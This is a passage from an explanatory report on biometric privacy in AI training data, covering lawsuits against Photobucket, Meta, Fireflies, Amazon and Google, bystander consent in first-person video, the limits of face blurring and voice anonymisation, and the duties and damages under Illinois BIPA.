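Brimmer also held that the plaintiffs could seek a court order but not damages. The law firm Olshan notes in *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed* that there has been no final decision on the merits. A ruling that Hughes accepted an arbitration clause therefore does not establish that her silence was valid consent to biometric training.

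Photobucket has since reversed its position, at least for a new service called Groupsy. In its *Biometric Information Privacy Policy* (2026), dated 11 August, the company promises not to license users' content or use their photographs to train AI. It is unclear whether the promise also covers dormant accounts on its older service.

The best defence of the 2024 plan is probably that its terms covered only photographs that users had made public. Even so, AI companies would have paid for facial measurements taken from pictures that visitors could view for free. Users who had joined to show photographs to other people had little reason to expect their pictures to be used this way.

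### Faces for Meta's smart glasses

On 4 September 2026 two parents, Francisco Alvarez of Illinois and Jeremy Wahl of California, sued Meta for themselves and their children. Their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), say that Meta used photographs from Facebook and Instagram to train and test NameTag, a face recognition system for its smart glasses, without the consent that BIPA requires. The complaint covers both users and people who never had accounts, according to Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026).

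*WIRED* reported in June that Meta's AI app contained inactive code for NameTag. According to The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026), analysts concluded that the system could turn a face captured by the glasses into a faceprint (a face template) and compare it with others on the wearer's phone. Meta could send updates to the phone's database, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. The code is evidence of what Meta was developing, but the claim that Meta trained the system on the plaintiffs' photographs remains an allegation.

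Meta calls the lawsuit meritless and says it has not released NameTag to consumers and has been open about using public social media data to improve its AI products. It has also denied building a central database of faces. The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent other people.

The plaintiffs allege that Meta used photographs both to train a network to tell faces apart and to make templates of particular people for the glasses to match. These uses need to be assessed separately because a template is made to single out a particular person, while a developer can at least argue that a network trained on many faces does not. Meta's denial that it has a central database is relevant to the claim about templates but does not address the claim about training.

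The plaintiffs also claim that Meta's image generators, Emu and Muse Image, retained information about people's identities after training on their photographs. They will need evidence specific to those models. Marshalkin's experiments showed that a network can compute numbers that distinguish people in new photographs without having stored any of those people's faces.

Even if Meta was as open as it says, telling people that their posts improve "AI products" does not tell them that a stranger's glasses may recognise them. It also informs them without asking whether they agree.

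Plaintiffs may have trouble proving that a company used their photographs. In an Illinois case with similar claims, Meta has asked a federal judge to dismiss it partly on the grounds that the plaintiffs cannot show this, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. Courts can reasonably require some connection between a plaintiff and the harm, but outsiders cannot inspect a private training set. If a court demands this proof before the company has to disclose its records, purpose limitation could become very hard to enforce.

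Deleting biometric templates does little to prevent secondary use if the company keeps the images or recordings it made them from. In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It kept their photographs, from which it could compute new templates.

### Iris images and public AI services

Universities often hold biometric data under stricter terms than social media companies do, but those terms may predate general-purpose AI. In *Generalist Multimodal LLMs Gain Biometric Expertise via Human Salience*, Piland, Dowling and colleagues (2026) used 224 images from the University of Notre Dame to test whether general AI models could distinguish healthy, genuine irises from diseased eyes and from attempts to fool a scanner, such as printouts and glass eyes.

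The university's consent forms barred other institutions that received the images from passing them to third parties, using them commercially or using them in a way that might embarrass or distress the participants. A licence also required each institution to get permission before publishing more than ten images from the dataset.

A researcher who uploads an iris image to a public AI service cannot guarantee that the terms of the image's licence will be met unless the provider has signed that licence. Piland and colleagues warn that a growing number of studies submit biometric data to such services. For their own tests, they used Google's Gemini, after their university had signed an agreement with Google, and a Llama model they could run locally.

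Respecting the consent forms limited which models the researchers could test but did not ruin the research. Gemini outperformed both human examiners and a specialised network when its instructions included experts' descriptions. Llama came close to the human examiners. With only 224 images, the exact ranking matters less than the researchers' ability to run the experiment within the terms of the consent forms.

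The experiment was probably not a secondary use, because the participants had given their images for biometric research and Piland and colleagues used them to test a biometric system, not to train Gemini. If a provider kept the images and trained a commercial model on them, that would be a secondary use and would break the promise about commercial use. The agreement with Google helps to enforce the original terms, but participants may still not have wanted Google to receive images of their eyes.

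### Decades of pooled brain recordings

Brain foundation models raise a harder question because developers train them before anyone has chosen a purpose. In *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) explain that developers hide short stretches of a recording and train the model to predict them. The model learns the regular patterns of brain activity without labels such as "seizure" or "schizophrenia". Later, someone adapts it to a particular task with a few labelled examples.

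Developers train models on recordings from hospitals and research laboratories, some of them decades old, often combined with data from commercial devices. The resulting models could be valuable. One, BrainWave, needed only five labelled examples to detect early Alzheimer's disease accurately. Such models might be especially useful for rare conditions, for which no hospital could easily collect enough labelled recordings to train a separate model. Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, for example, affects about one person in a million each year.

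The startup Piramidal is working with the Cleveland Clinic to test a model that assists neurologists in intensive care, and Muse has built models into headbands that track sleep. A recording that a hospital made decades ago to investigate epilepsy could help train a model that another company later adapts for a consumer product.

The GDPR's compatibility test compares a new purpose with the old one, but at this stage of training the developer may not have a new purpose yet. Calling the purpose "brain research" would be too vague to limit how the data is used. Judging each adaptation of the model separately would be more informative. For example, many patients would probably approve of a seizure detector, which serves medical aims, but the same model could also be adapted into a stress monitor that serves an employer.

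None of this shows that developers have broken the law, and the Common Rule may not cover research on recordings without names. But Hanley and colleagues argue that people have a stronger claim to protection for brain data than for text or images, because it comes from the body and because clinics and laboratories collected it under strict rules. They suggest governing it through stewardship and collective decisions instead of ownership or copyright. That seems sensible for old recordings, since many of the patients have died or would be impossible to find.

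### What would have limited the reuse

Several measures could strengthen purpose limitation. Tiered consent lets people accept or refuse each kind of use separately. Under dynamic consent, which Jane Kaye and colleagues described for medical research in 2015, participants answer new requests through a website or app and can change their earlier answers. An expiry date requires the holder to delete the data after a set period. A data-use agreement binds a named recipient by contract. A licence can also bind later users, by requiring anyone who passes on the data, or a model trained on it, to impose the same restrictions.

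The table shows what each would probably have changed.

| Remedy | Photobucket | Meta, if the claims are true | Notre Dame | Brain recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered consent | Users could keep their photographs online and refuse training | Users could post photographs and refuse face recognition | Little, since public AI services were hard to foresee | Little, for the same reason |
| Dynamic consent | Photobucket would need a reply before any sale | Meta would have to ask users about NameTag | Participants could decide about each AI service | Only patients whom hospitals can still find could decide |
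| Expiry date | Dormant albums would have disappeared before 2024 | Meta would have fewer old photographs | The dataset might no longer exist | The oldest recordings would be gone |
| Data-use agreement | Buyers would have limits, but Photobucket would set them | Nothing, since Meta already held the photographs | It made the Gemini tests possible | Hospitals could limit what developers do |
| Licence binding later users | Limits would survive a resale | Nothing while Meta kept the data | Limits would follow further copies | Limits could follow the model to each new use |

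Treating silence as refusal would have mattered more in Photobucket's case than offering extra choices. Extra choices change little if the company records a yes to each one for people who never reply. Photobucket would have been unable to license most of the dormant archive as it wanted, but those users had never offered their photos for that purpose.

Dynamic consent conflicts with the common practice of removing names from recordings to protect patients. Once a hospital has done this permanently, nobody can ask the patients about a new use. The BEACON researchers avoided this problem by keeping a private table of players' names, but that table could be stolen. People who answer requests for consent may also differ from those who do not. If older or sicker patients reply less often, a seizure detector trained only on willing participants could work worse for them.

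Expiry dates are useful for forgotten accounts because they don't depend on the user replying. BIPA requires companies to destroy biometric identifiers within three years of a person's last interaction with them, or earlier if the original purpose has been met. A three-year limit on photographs would have emptied Pierce's account by 2017. It might also have destroyed some families' only copies of their pictures, so a host would have to warn users first. In hospitals, the same limit would delete recordings of rare diseases that could take decades to replace. Short expiry dates therefore suit templates better than original recordings, because templates are easy to recompute with permission.

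Data-use agreements have the best practical evidence, since Notre Dame's allowed a useful experiment to go ahead. They work when data moves from one organisation to another, so they would not address Meta's alleged conduct, in which the company changed the purpose of the photographs without giving them to anyone. Users would need either a law restricting the company that holds the data or a promise from that company that they could enforce.

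Licences can bind later users of a dataset or model, but their terms are hard to enforce. Copies of withdrawn face datasets continued to circulate on file-sharing sites, and a developer who downloads one there may never have agreed to any terms. A licence for a model trained on patients' brain data could forbid employers from using it to monitor staff. But the patients would not normally be parties to that licence, so they would depend on the hospital or developer to discover a violation and sue.

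The consent remedies also help only people who are asked, so asking every user for new consent would still miss non-users who appear in their photographs. Sean Hughes never had a Photobucket account, but Niki Hughes had uploaded photographs of him. Courthouse News reported that the lawsuit includes people like him, who cannot opt out.

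## Bystanders who are recorded without taking part

Suppose a company pays Dana to wear camera glasses for a week so that it can train a household robot on video of ordinary life. She reads and signs the consent form. On the second day she walks through a hospital waiting room with the camera running. The glasses record a man with a bandaged hand, a nurse calling a patient by her full name, an old man with dementia who keeps asking for his wife, and a girl of about six asleep across two chairs.

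Dana is a participant because she and the company chose to make the recording. The other people in the room had no part in that choice, so they are bystanders. By signing, Dana allowed the company to use her voice and the movements of her hands, but she could not give it permission to use the bandaged man's face. A person who consents gives up a claim of their own. They can give up someone else's claim only if they have authority to act for that person, as a parent usually has for a young child, and Dana has no such authority over anyone in the room.

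Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, explain that the federal Wiretap Act generally lets one party to a conversation permit its recording, while California requires everyone's consent for confidential conversations. The one-party rule is easier to defend when a person keeps a record of what others told her than when a company wants to train AI on their voices.

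Recording people without their consent isn't always wrong. People in a waiting room see and overhear one another without asking. But the company needs some justification other than Dana's consent for training on footage of the strangers she filmed.

### Notice, public places and good causes

The company could give notice with a sign at the entrance or a light on the glasses. Notice helps people who see it, understand it and can easily leave. A patient who walks out of a waiting room may lose the appointment, and the man with dementia may not understand the sign. A light also shows only that a camera is on, not that the footage may be used for training. Some wearers even hide that the camera is on. In October 2025, 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling the recording light on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses for $60.

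For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), Tamara Denning, Zakariya Dehlawi and Tadayoshi Kohno interviewed 31 people in cafés who had been near someone wearing augmented reality glasses. Most were indifferent or negative about the glasses. Some wanted the wearer to ask permission before recording, and some were interested in devices that block recording. The study is small and old, but it is a reason not to treat a bystander's silence as agreement.

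The company might answer that the waiting room is open to the public, so nobody there could expect to go unobserved, but this argument works better for a crowd crossing a city square, where a video reveals little about anyone. It resembles the argument from publication, except that the bystanders published nothing. A man sitting in a cancer clinic accepts that other patients will see him, and most of them will soon forget him, but a company can store a video of him for years and search it. His presence there also suggests that he is ill, even if the camera captures nothing else about him.

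A third justification is the benefit to other people. A robot trained on Dana's footage might one day help disabled people live at home, and societies accept small intrusions for large public benefits, as when epidemiologists study medical records without asking each patient. But this justifies recording these particular strangers only if the benefit depends on it, and often it doesn't. The company could film volunteers in a mock waiting room instead. *EgoEMS* (2025), a dataset for assisting emergency medical crews, uses footage of simulated emergencies, even though emergency care offers a stronger justification for recording bystanders than most subjects do.

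In Europe, someone who films for purely personal or household reasons is exempt from the GDPR. Dana is not exempt, because a company is paying her to film. Even an unpaid wearer might not qualify. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put up a camera after repeated attacks on his house, and it also filmed the public footpath. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice, applying an earlier law with the same exemption, held that this was not a purely household activity. Recital 18 of the GDPR adds that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household recording, so the exemption does not cover a company that trains on people's home videos.

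### People who never signed up

Katelin Cruz joined an online meeting of an Illinois group, Western Illinois Dreamers, on 18 November 2025. Someone using the group's account switched on Fireflies, an AI assistant that records and transcribes meetings. According to the complaint in *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2025), the software analysed her voice to tell her apart from the other speakers and labelled her statements in the transcript. She had no account and had never accepted the company's terms. The software could announce its presence, but Cruz claims it gave no notice that it was collecting voiceprints. She sued under BIPA that December, and Top Class Actions (2026) reported a similar suit by Ethan Fricker in March.

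Cruz does not claim that Fireflies trained a model on her voice, and she still has to show that the company made a voiceprint. Software might sort the voices in one call into "speaker 1" and "speaker 2" without being able to recognise either one the following week, and a court that follows *Zellmer* would ask whether it could. Another plaintiff lost on this point in April 2026, when a federal judge dismissed a suit over photographs taken at Northwestern University events because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that the photo-sharing platform collected biometric identifiers (Bloomberg Law, *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos*, 2026).

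Meetings also put pressure on people to accept a recording. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that participants, especially at work, may stay silent rather than disrupt the session. Another firm, Smith, Gambrell & Russell, warns in *AI Note-Takers, Biometric Privacy, and the Battle Over BIPA Damages* that an organisation which switches on an AI note-taker may be liable along with the vendor. That seems morally right too, since the host is the one person who could easily ask everybody beforehand.

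A suit against Granola, another meeting assistant, does concern training. Granola allegedly captures sound from a user's own computer, so no visible bot joins the call, and advertises this as an advantage. Bleicher and Landis write that, according to the complaint, the company uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models by default on some plans. Account holders can opt out, but the other people in the meeting cannot. Bystanders have also joined a suit against Meta, claiming that it trained AI on videos from its smart glasses, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*.

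Google's Nest doorbells and cameras raise the same problem on the street. Owners can turn on a feature that recognises familiar faces. Plaintiffs claim that the camera then makes a faceprint of everyone who passes, compares it with the owner's library and stores it whether or not it matches. *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) reports that on 4 September 2026 Judge Edward Davila combined three of these suits as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation* and set a deadline of 19 October for a single amended complaint. The claims are unproven and concern recognition rather than training. *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026) reports a similar suit over visitors' faces recorded by Amazon's Ring cameras.

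Google does not offer Nest's face recognition feature in Illinois, and it tells owners elsewhere to check local privacy laws before saving anyone's face, according to Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026). A homeowner who follows this advice still has no practical way to ask a delivery driver for permission before the camera scans her face.

The clearest ruling on people who never registered concerns Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Julia Bloom Stebbins had not enrolled in Voice ID, which recognises users by their voices. She claimed that when she spoke near Jason Stebbins's device, Alexa took her voiceprint to check whether it matched his. Amazon replied that she was a "total stranger" whom it could not identify. Maatman and Zmick explain in *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed* that the court let her claim continue in November 2023 because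 BIPA does not require any relationship between the person and the company. On this reasoning, a visiting neighbour who asks Alexa for the weather could sue.

Amazon's point about strangers would be stronger under the capability test that *Zellmer* adopted the following year. The Alexa case may never settle the matter. In November 2025 the judge allowed two plaintiffs, who had both enrolled in Voice ID, to represent people in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint. *Gunderson v. Amazon.com, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2025) puts the number of enrolled Illinois users at about 1.18 million, and Bloom Stebbins is no longer listed as a named plaintiff. Amazon said it would seek to appeal, according to Top Class Actions (2025).

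### Strangers in first-person video

Researchers who collect first-person video usually justify recording bystanders by removing whatever could identify them. *Ego4D* (2021) describes one of the best-known collections, with 3,670 hours of daily life filmed by 931 camera wearers in 74 locations. Each university in the project set its own policy. Typically, either everyone in a controlled setting gave informed consent, or the wearer filmed in public and the researchers blurred faces and other identifying details. People agreed to leave their faces unblurred in 612 hours of the video. One university's plan relied on a waiver of consent for bystanders in public.

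People spent 780 hours removing those details from 500 hours of the collection's video. At that rate, the whole collection would need about 5,700 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person. A company with a much larger collection would be strongly tempted to leave the job entirely to software.

*SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for a dataset used to test whether AI can answer questions about a wearer's past. The researchers scheduled public activities for quiet times where possible and avoided places where people expect more privacy. They cut every indoor segment that showed the face of someone who had not consented. Outdoors, software blurred faces and a person checked the result. The researchers also removed any direct interaction with an outsider and published transcripts instead of the original audio. Under these rules, Dana's walk through the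 waiting room would not have appeared in the dataset.

Filming at home captures fewer strangers but doesn't exclude them entirely, and a homeowner's permission to film doesn't cover a guest's face. For *Ego-OSCAR* (2026), contributors recorded chores such as cooking and laundry in places where the owner had given permission. Household members and visitors still appeared, so the researchers blurred faces and screens before release.

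Blurring footage before release also doesn't stop the people who handle the original from seeing or sharing it. In *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet* (2022), Eileen Guo of *MIT Technology Review* reported that contract workers in Venezuela had posted online some of the intimate pictures they labelled to help train AI. Test versions of iRobot's vacuum cleaners had taken the pictures in 2020. iRobot said that the people testing the robots had signed agreements, that the machines carried bright stickers announcing the recording, and that testers had to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the way. Yet the pictures that reached strangers included one of a boy who looked eight or nine, lying on a hallway floor.

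Newer household robots may record much more. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot that a remote operator can control when it meets an unfamiliar chore. The operator sees through the robot's cameras, and 1X hopes to learn from these sessions. The company said it could blur people in the operator's view. The owner decides whether to schedule a session, so a visitor or cleaner relies on the owner to tell them about it.

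### How well blurring works

Blurring software first runs a face detector, which draws a box around each face it finds in a video frame. The software then replaces each pixel in the box with a weighted average of the pixels around it, or covers the box with a solid colour. Any faces that the detector misses remain visible.

Many face detectors were trained on photographs taken at eye level, but a head-mounted camera often records faces from above or at the distorted edge of the picture. *RoboCap-10k* (2026) describes workplace video for training robots, in which customers and passers-by routinely appear. The researchers trained their own detector on about 1,000 hours of footage with faces marked by people. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024) reports an audit of an existing detector on video from people's daily lives. The table gives the results of the audit and of the best detector in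 the workplace comparison.

| Footage | Share of faces missed |
|---|---|
| Daily life, typical frames | Under 1% |
| Daily life, most difficult footage | Under 13% |
| Workplaces, eye cameras | 11% |
| Workplaces, smallest faces | 30% |

The weakest detector in the workplace comparison found fewer than 2% of the smallest faces, so a company needs to test its software on footage like its own. Small faces are also harder for recognition systems to match, which makes those misses somewhat less serious.

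Even a detector that finds 99% of faces can leave a bystander's face exposed in some frames of a clip. A bystander in view for ten seconds appears in about 300 frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of catching the face in every frame would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Real misses tend to cluster, for example when someone turns sideways, but a single sharp frame left unblurred may be enough to compute a face template. *RoboCap-10k* and *EgoEMS* therefore tracked each face forwards and backwards through the video, so they could also blur it in frames the detector had missed.

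Making a face detector more sensitive also blurs more things that are not faces. In robot training video, these are often the camera wearer's hands or the object they are holding, which need to be visible for training.

Blurring faces often does little harm to training. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that blurring the faces in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for teaching models to recognise objects, lowered the models' overall accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The loss is larger when a model has to learn about people. *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (Håkon Hukkelås and Frank Lindseth, 2023) found that blurring or masking substantially reduced performance at tasks such as detecting people and estimating their poses, especially when it covered the whole body. Replacing faces with realistic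 artificial ones caused little loss. A company that trains a robot to wash dishes can therefore hardly claim to need strangers' faces, though a company that trains a model to read expressions could not use blurred ones.

People can be recognised even when their faces are hidden. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) reports that blurring faces had a "surprisingly small" effect on the performance of software that finds the same person in different camera views. The researchers welcomed this because others could do such research on blurred data, but it also means that blurring gave the people in the images little protection from this kind of tracking. According to Baird Holm, Google's Nest feature already uses body size and clothing colour to help identify people whose faces are hidden.

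Clothing mostly helps to follow someone within a day, but a person's gait stays recognizable for longer. Jinkai Zheng and colleagues (2022) tested gait recognition on people filmed in a supermarket, using only silhouettes and three-dimensional body models. The system's top match was correct about 46% of the time in a test with 1,000 people, compared with about 0.1% by chance. That is far too unreliable to prove who someone is, but it could produce a short list for a person to check. Colleagues might recognize the man in the waiting room by his bandaged hand, without any software.

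One way to protect bystanders is to replace each person in a video with an artificial one. *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) describes a system that does this while trying to preserve the action and surroundings. The researchers tested it on video from camera glasses at the Belvedere Museum in Vienna, where some of the methods they compared also altered people in the paintings. Replacing the whole body should hide much more than blurring does, but a faithful copy of someone's movements could preserve their gait.

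Researchers also have to decide what to hide. For *EgoVeil* (2026), ten people wore Meta's glasses, recorded about six hours of daily life and marked what they wanted to obscure. A model then learned from their choices. This approach works for the wearer's own medicine bottles and computer screen, but the people they filmed had no say. A man with a bandage, for example, might object to an image that the wearer would never think to mark.

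### Altering voices

The simplest way to disguise a voice is to shift its pitch, but someone who guesses the size of the shift can reverse it. More advanced systems separate the words and intonation from an embedding of how the person sounds. They replace that embedding with an artificial one, often made by averaging those of several other speakers, and synthesise the sentence again. The new recording should keep most of the words, though a speech recogniser may make more mistakes on it.

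How well voice conversion protects speakers depends on what the attacker knows. Brij Mohan Lal Srivastava and colleagues tested three methods in *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (2020). The methods gave some protection against attackers who knew little about the alteration, but did not effectively protect speakers from an attacker who knew which kind of conversion had been used and how. A company that publishes both its data and its method, as good scientific practice encourages, makes this informed attack easier.

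Changing a voice also leaves the person's words intact. If the nurse in Dana's recording calls out a patient's full name, the artificial voice will say the same name. Software or a human reviewer has to find and remove the name, as the researchers did with private remarks in the transcripts for *SuperMemory-VQA*. If a model doesn't need bystanders' speech, deleting it is safer than disguising the voices.

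### Children and people who cannot consent

Most adults in the waiting room could say yes or no if Dana asked them, but the sleeping girl and the man with dementia may be unable to give valid consent. A parent or legal guardian may be able to decide for them, though Dana would have to find that person and explain the recording. She also cannot assume that the adult sitting next to the girl is her parent.

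Courts have been reluctant to bind children to agreements that adults accepted. In an earlier ruling in the Alexa case, the court sent two adults' claims to private arbitration because they had accepted Amazon's terms. It declined to send the claims of a child, "E.G.", who had signed nothing, to arbitration without further argument, according to Law Street Media's *Court Sends Amazon Alexa BIPA Plaintiffs to Arbitration*.

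Technical safeguards such as face blurring may also work less well for children. *The Visual Experience Dataset* reports that most of the face detectors considered for the project performed worse on the faces of children and of people who were not white. The project chose a more consistent detector, but a company that used a worse one would leave children's faces unblurred more often than adults'.

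In the Nest litigation, one complaint alleges that Google has no system for identifying and excluding children. The drawback of such a system is that the camera would have to analyse every face to estimate who was a child. Blurring everyone who has not consented avoids this, and also covers adults who lack the capacity to consent, which no camera can reliably judge from a face.

A household robot needs to recognise a toddler on the floor, and one trained without footage of children or disabled people might be dangerous to them. A company can collect this footage by recruiting families, asking the parents for permission, and stopping if a child seems unhappy about being filmed. For adults with dementia, it can involve a guardian and respect any sign of distress. It doesn't need footage of a stranger's child asleep in a hospital, so Dana should switch off the glasses before she goes in.

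## Illinois BIPA and other US biometric laws

The United States has no general federal law on biometric data, so a company's duties depend mostly on the state. Illinois has one of the strictest statutes. According to the ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)*, the state's legislature passed BIPA unanimously in 2008, when companies were trying out finger scanners in Illinois grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) does not mention AI, but it applies to most private organisations that obtain a listed identifier, such as a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry, even if they use it only as training data.

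### The five duties

Section 15 of the Act imposes five duties. The table shows what each probably means for a company that computes face templates or voiceprints while training a model.

| Subsection | Duty | Consequence for training |
|---|---|---|
| 15(a) | Publish and follow a policy for destroying the data once its initial purpose is met, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company if that is earlier | The company cannot keep templates indefinitely in case a later model needs them |
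| 15(b) | Before obtaining the data, give written notice of the collection, its purpose and its duration, and get a written release | The company has to reach every person before it scans their recordings |
| 15(c) | Do not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data | The company cannot sell a dataset of templates, even with consent |
| 15(d) | Do not disclose the data without consent, apart from a few exceptions such as a court's warrant | The company needs permission to publish templates or share them with contractors |
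| 15(e) | Protect the data with the care that is reasonable in the industry, and at least as well as other confidential data | Stored templates need security at least as good as that for account numbers |

The second duty is the hardest for developers who scrape recordings, because they usually have no way to contact the people in them. It also covers companies that purchase or "otherwise obtain" an identifier, so a developer cannot avoid it by downloading face measurements that somebody else made. The notice must also be specific. Amazon told Alexa users that its Voice ID feature would learn to recognise their voices, but not that it was collecting a voiceprint. Maatman and Zmick report that the judge called the matter "a close call" and let the users' claim proceed. A form that asks only for permission to "improve our speech technology" would be even easier to challenge.

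Section 15(a) is hard to apply to scraped data. A narrator whose audiobook ends up in a training set may never interact with the developer, so it is unclear when the three-year retention limit starts to run. The developer must still destroy the data once it has fulfilled its initial purpose for collecting it, but it could try to define that purpose as training all its future models.

Section 15(c) has no exception for consent. Read literally, it might stop a company from charging for any product built with voiceprints, even if every speaker had signed a release. James Robart, a federal judge in Washington State, read it more narrowly in 2021. He held that the ban covers companies that give others access to biometric data in return for something of value, which can include selling a product that has the data built into it. On that reading, a voice model's developer would violate section 15(c)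 only if the finished model contained voiceprints, and whether such models do is disputed.

A company must also control the data before these duties apply. Samsung's Gallery app creates face templates on users' phones to group pictures of the same person. In *G.T. v. Samsung*, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled for Samsung because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the company could access, change or use the templates. The court compared Samsung to the seller of a drawing tool, who does not control the portraits that customers make with it, according to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026).

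The ruling in *G.T.* could help companies that train models on users' own devices. In federated learning, each phone computes how its data would change a model's weights and sends the developer only those changes. A developer who never receives a template has a good argument under *G.T.* However, the weight changes can themselves reveal information about the data, and the case did not concern them.

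### Who is exempt

BIPA does not apply to state and local government agencies or to contractors working for them. It also excludes information that a health care provider captures from a patient, and information collected for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Recordings of patients' voices that a hospital makes to diagnose depression would therefore probably fall outside the Act. In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), which concerned nurses who scanned their fingerprints to open medicine cabinets, the Illinois Supreme Court held that this exemption can also cover health workers' biometric information.

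Companies cannot claim BIPA's health care exemption just because their products relate to health. Gunnar Optiks, which sells glasses online, first argued that its customers were patients in a health care setting, but an Illinois appeals court disagreed. In a later federal case, Gunnar argued that it had collected the data for health care treatment. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case, but the Seventh Circuit revived it in July 2026, according to Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*.

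BIPA's exemption for financial institutions covers more organisations than its name suggests. *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026) describes a 2022 ruling that Northwestern University was exempt because it lends significant sums to students. The same reasoning could allow a private university to build a dataset of face templates without following BIPA.

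BIPA's exemption for financial institutions also protects some voice technology companies. Nuance supplied software that a financial firm used to recognise callers by voice, and a customer sued because Nuance had not obtained her written consent. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit held in August 2026 that Nuance was exempt. BIPA does not apply "in any manner" to an exempt institution, so a company like Nuance could argue that BIPA also allows it to train new models on callers' voiceprints, although *Cisneros* concerned recognising callers, not training.

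### Who can sue, and for how much

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person whose rights under the Act were violated does not have to show further harm, such as identity theft. This matters for AI training because people can rarely show that a particular model caused them a loss.

The Act sets damages at $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless violation, or the plaintiff's actual losses if they are greater. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company commits a new violation every time it scans or transmits someone's data without consent. White Castle, a restaurant chain whose employees scanned their fingerprints at work, had warned of "annihilative liability", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*.

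The legislature responded by amending the Act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now owes that person at most one recovery for the collection. The legislature did not specify whether the amendment applied to pending lawsuits. During the argument in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, one Seventh Circuit judge said that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change", according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

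On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled that BIPA's damages amendment covers pending cases. Chief Judge Michael Brennan reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, not what companies had to do, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). The decision binds federal trial courts in Illinois. State courts could disagree, and no Illinois appeals court had ruled on the issue by then, according to Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

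Suppose a company collects voiceprints from 10,000 Illinois speakers without consent, using 100 recordings of each. The table shows its maximum statutory damages under three ways of counting violations.

| Counting method | Violations | At $1,000 | At $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each recording | 1,000,000 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Each person | 10,000 | $10 million | $50 million |
| Each person, under each of the five duties | 50,000 | $50 million | $250 million |

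The amendment replaces the first method with the second for collection. The third comes from *Rogers v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), a complaint that the law firm Loevy & Loevy filed for plaintiffs suing the chipmaker over its voice models. The plaintiffs argue that a person can recover separately for each duty a company breaks. The amendment's text gives them some support, because it limits damages for collection and disclosure but does not mention the other three duties.

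The limit on disclosure also applies separately to each recipient. If the company published its 10,000 voiceprints and 1,000 other companies downloaded them, it could have committed 10 million violations, with damages of $10 billion at the lower rate. A judge would be unlikely to award that much. The Act provides only that a plaintiff "may recover" damages, and the trial judge in a case against Amazon said he could reduce an unconstitutionally excessive award. Publishing biometric data is still much riskier under BIPA than keeping it inside one company.

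### Diversity in Faces

A person with a strong complaint about training data may be unable to use BIPA if the company handled the data in another state. The best-known example began in 2014, when Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, released a dataset of about 100 million photographs that users had uploaded over the previous decade. IBM researchers later selected a million of them to make a dataset called Diversity in Faces.

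IBM built the dataset because face recognition systems were less accurate for women and people with darker skin, and its researchers wanted to help developers check whether their training images were varied enough. They applied ten sets of measurements to the faces, covering distances between features, symmetry, skin colour, and estimated age and gender. IBM gave the dataset for free to researchers who completed a questionnaire. Its terms barred commercial use and any attempt to identify the people pictured. In March 2019 NBC News reported that IBM had not told those people about the dataset.

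Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, had uploaded some of the photographs. The Western District of Washington's *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022) records that the dataset contained at least 61 of Vance's pictures and 24 of Janecyk's. Vance appeared in some of his own pictures, and Janecyk in at least one. Janecyk also photographed people on the streets of Chicago and did not know most of their names. IBM had therefore measured the faces of bystanders whom even he could not have asked for permission.

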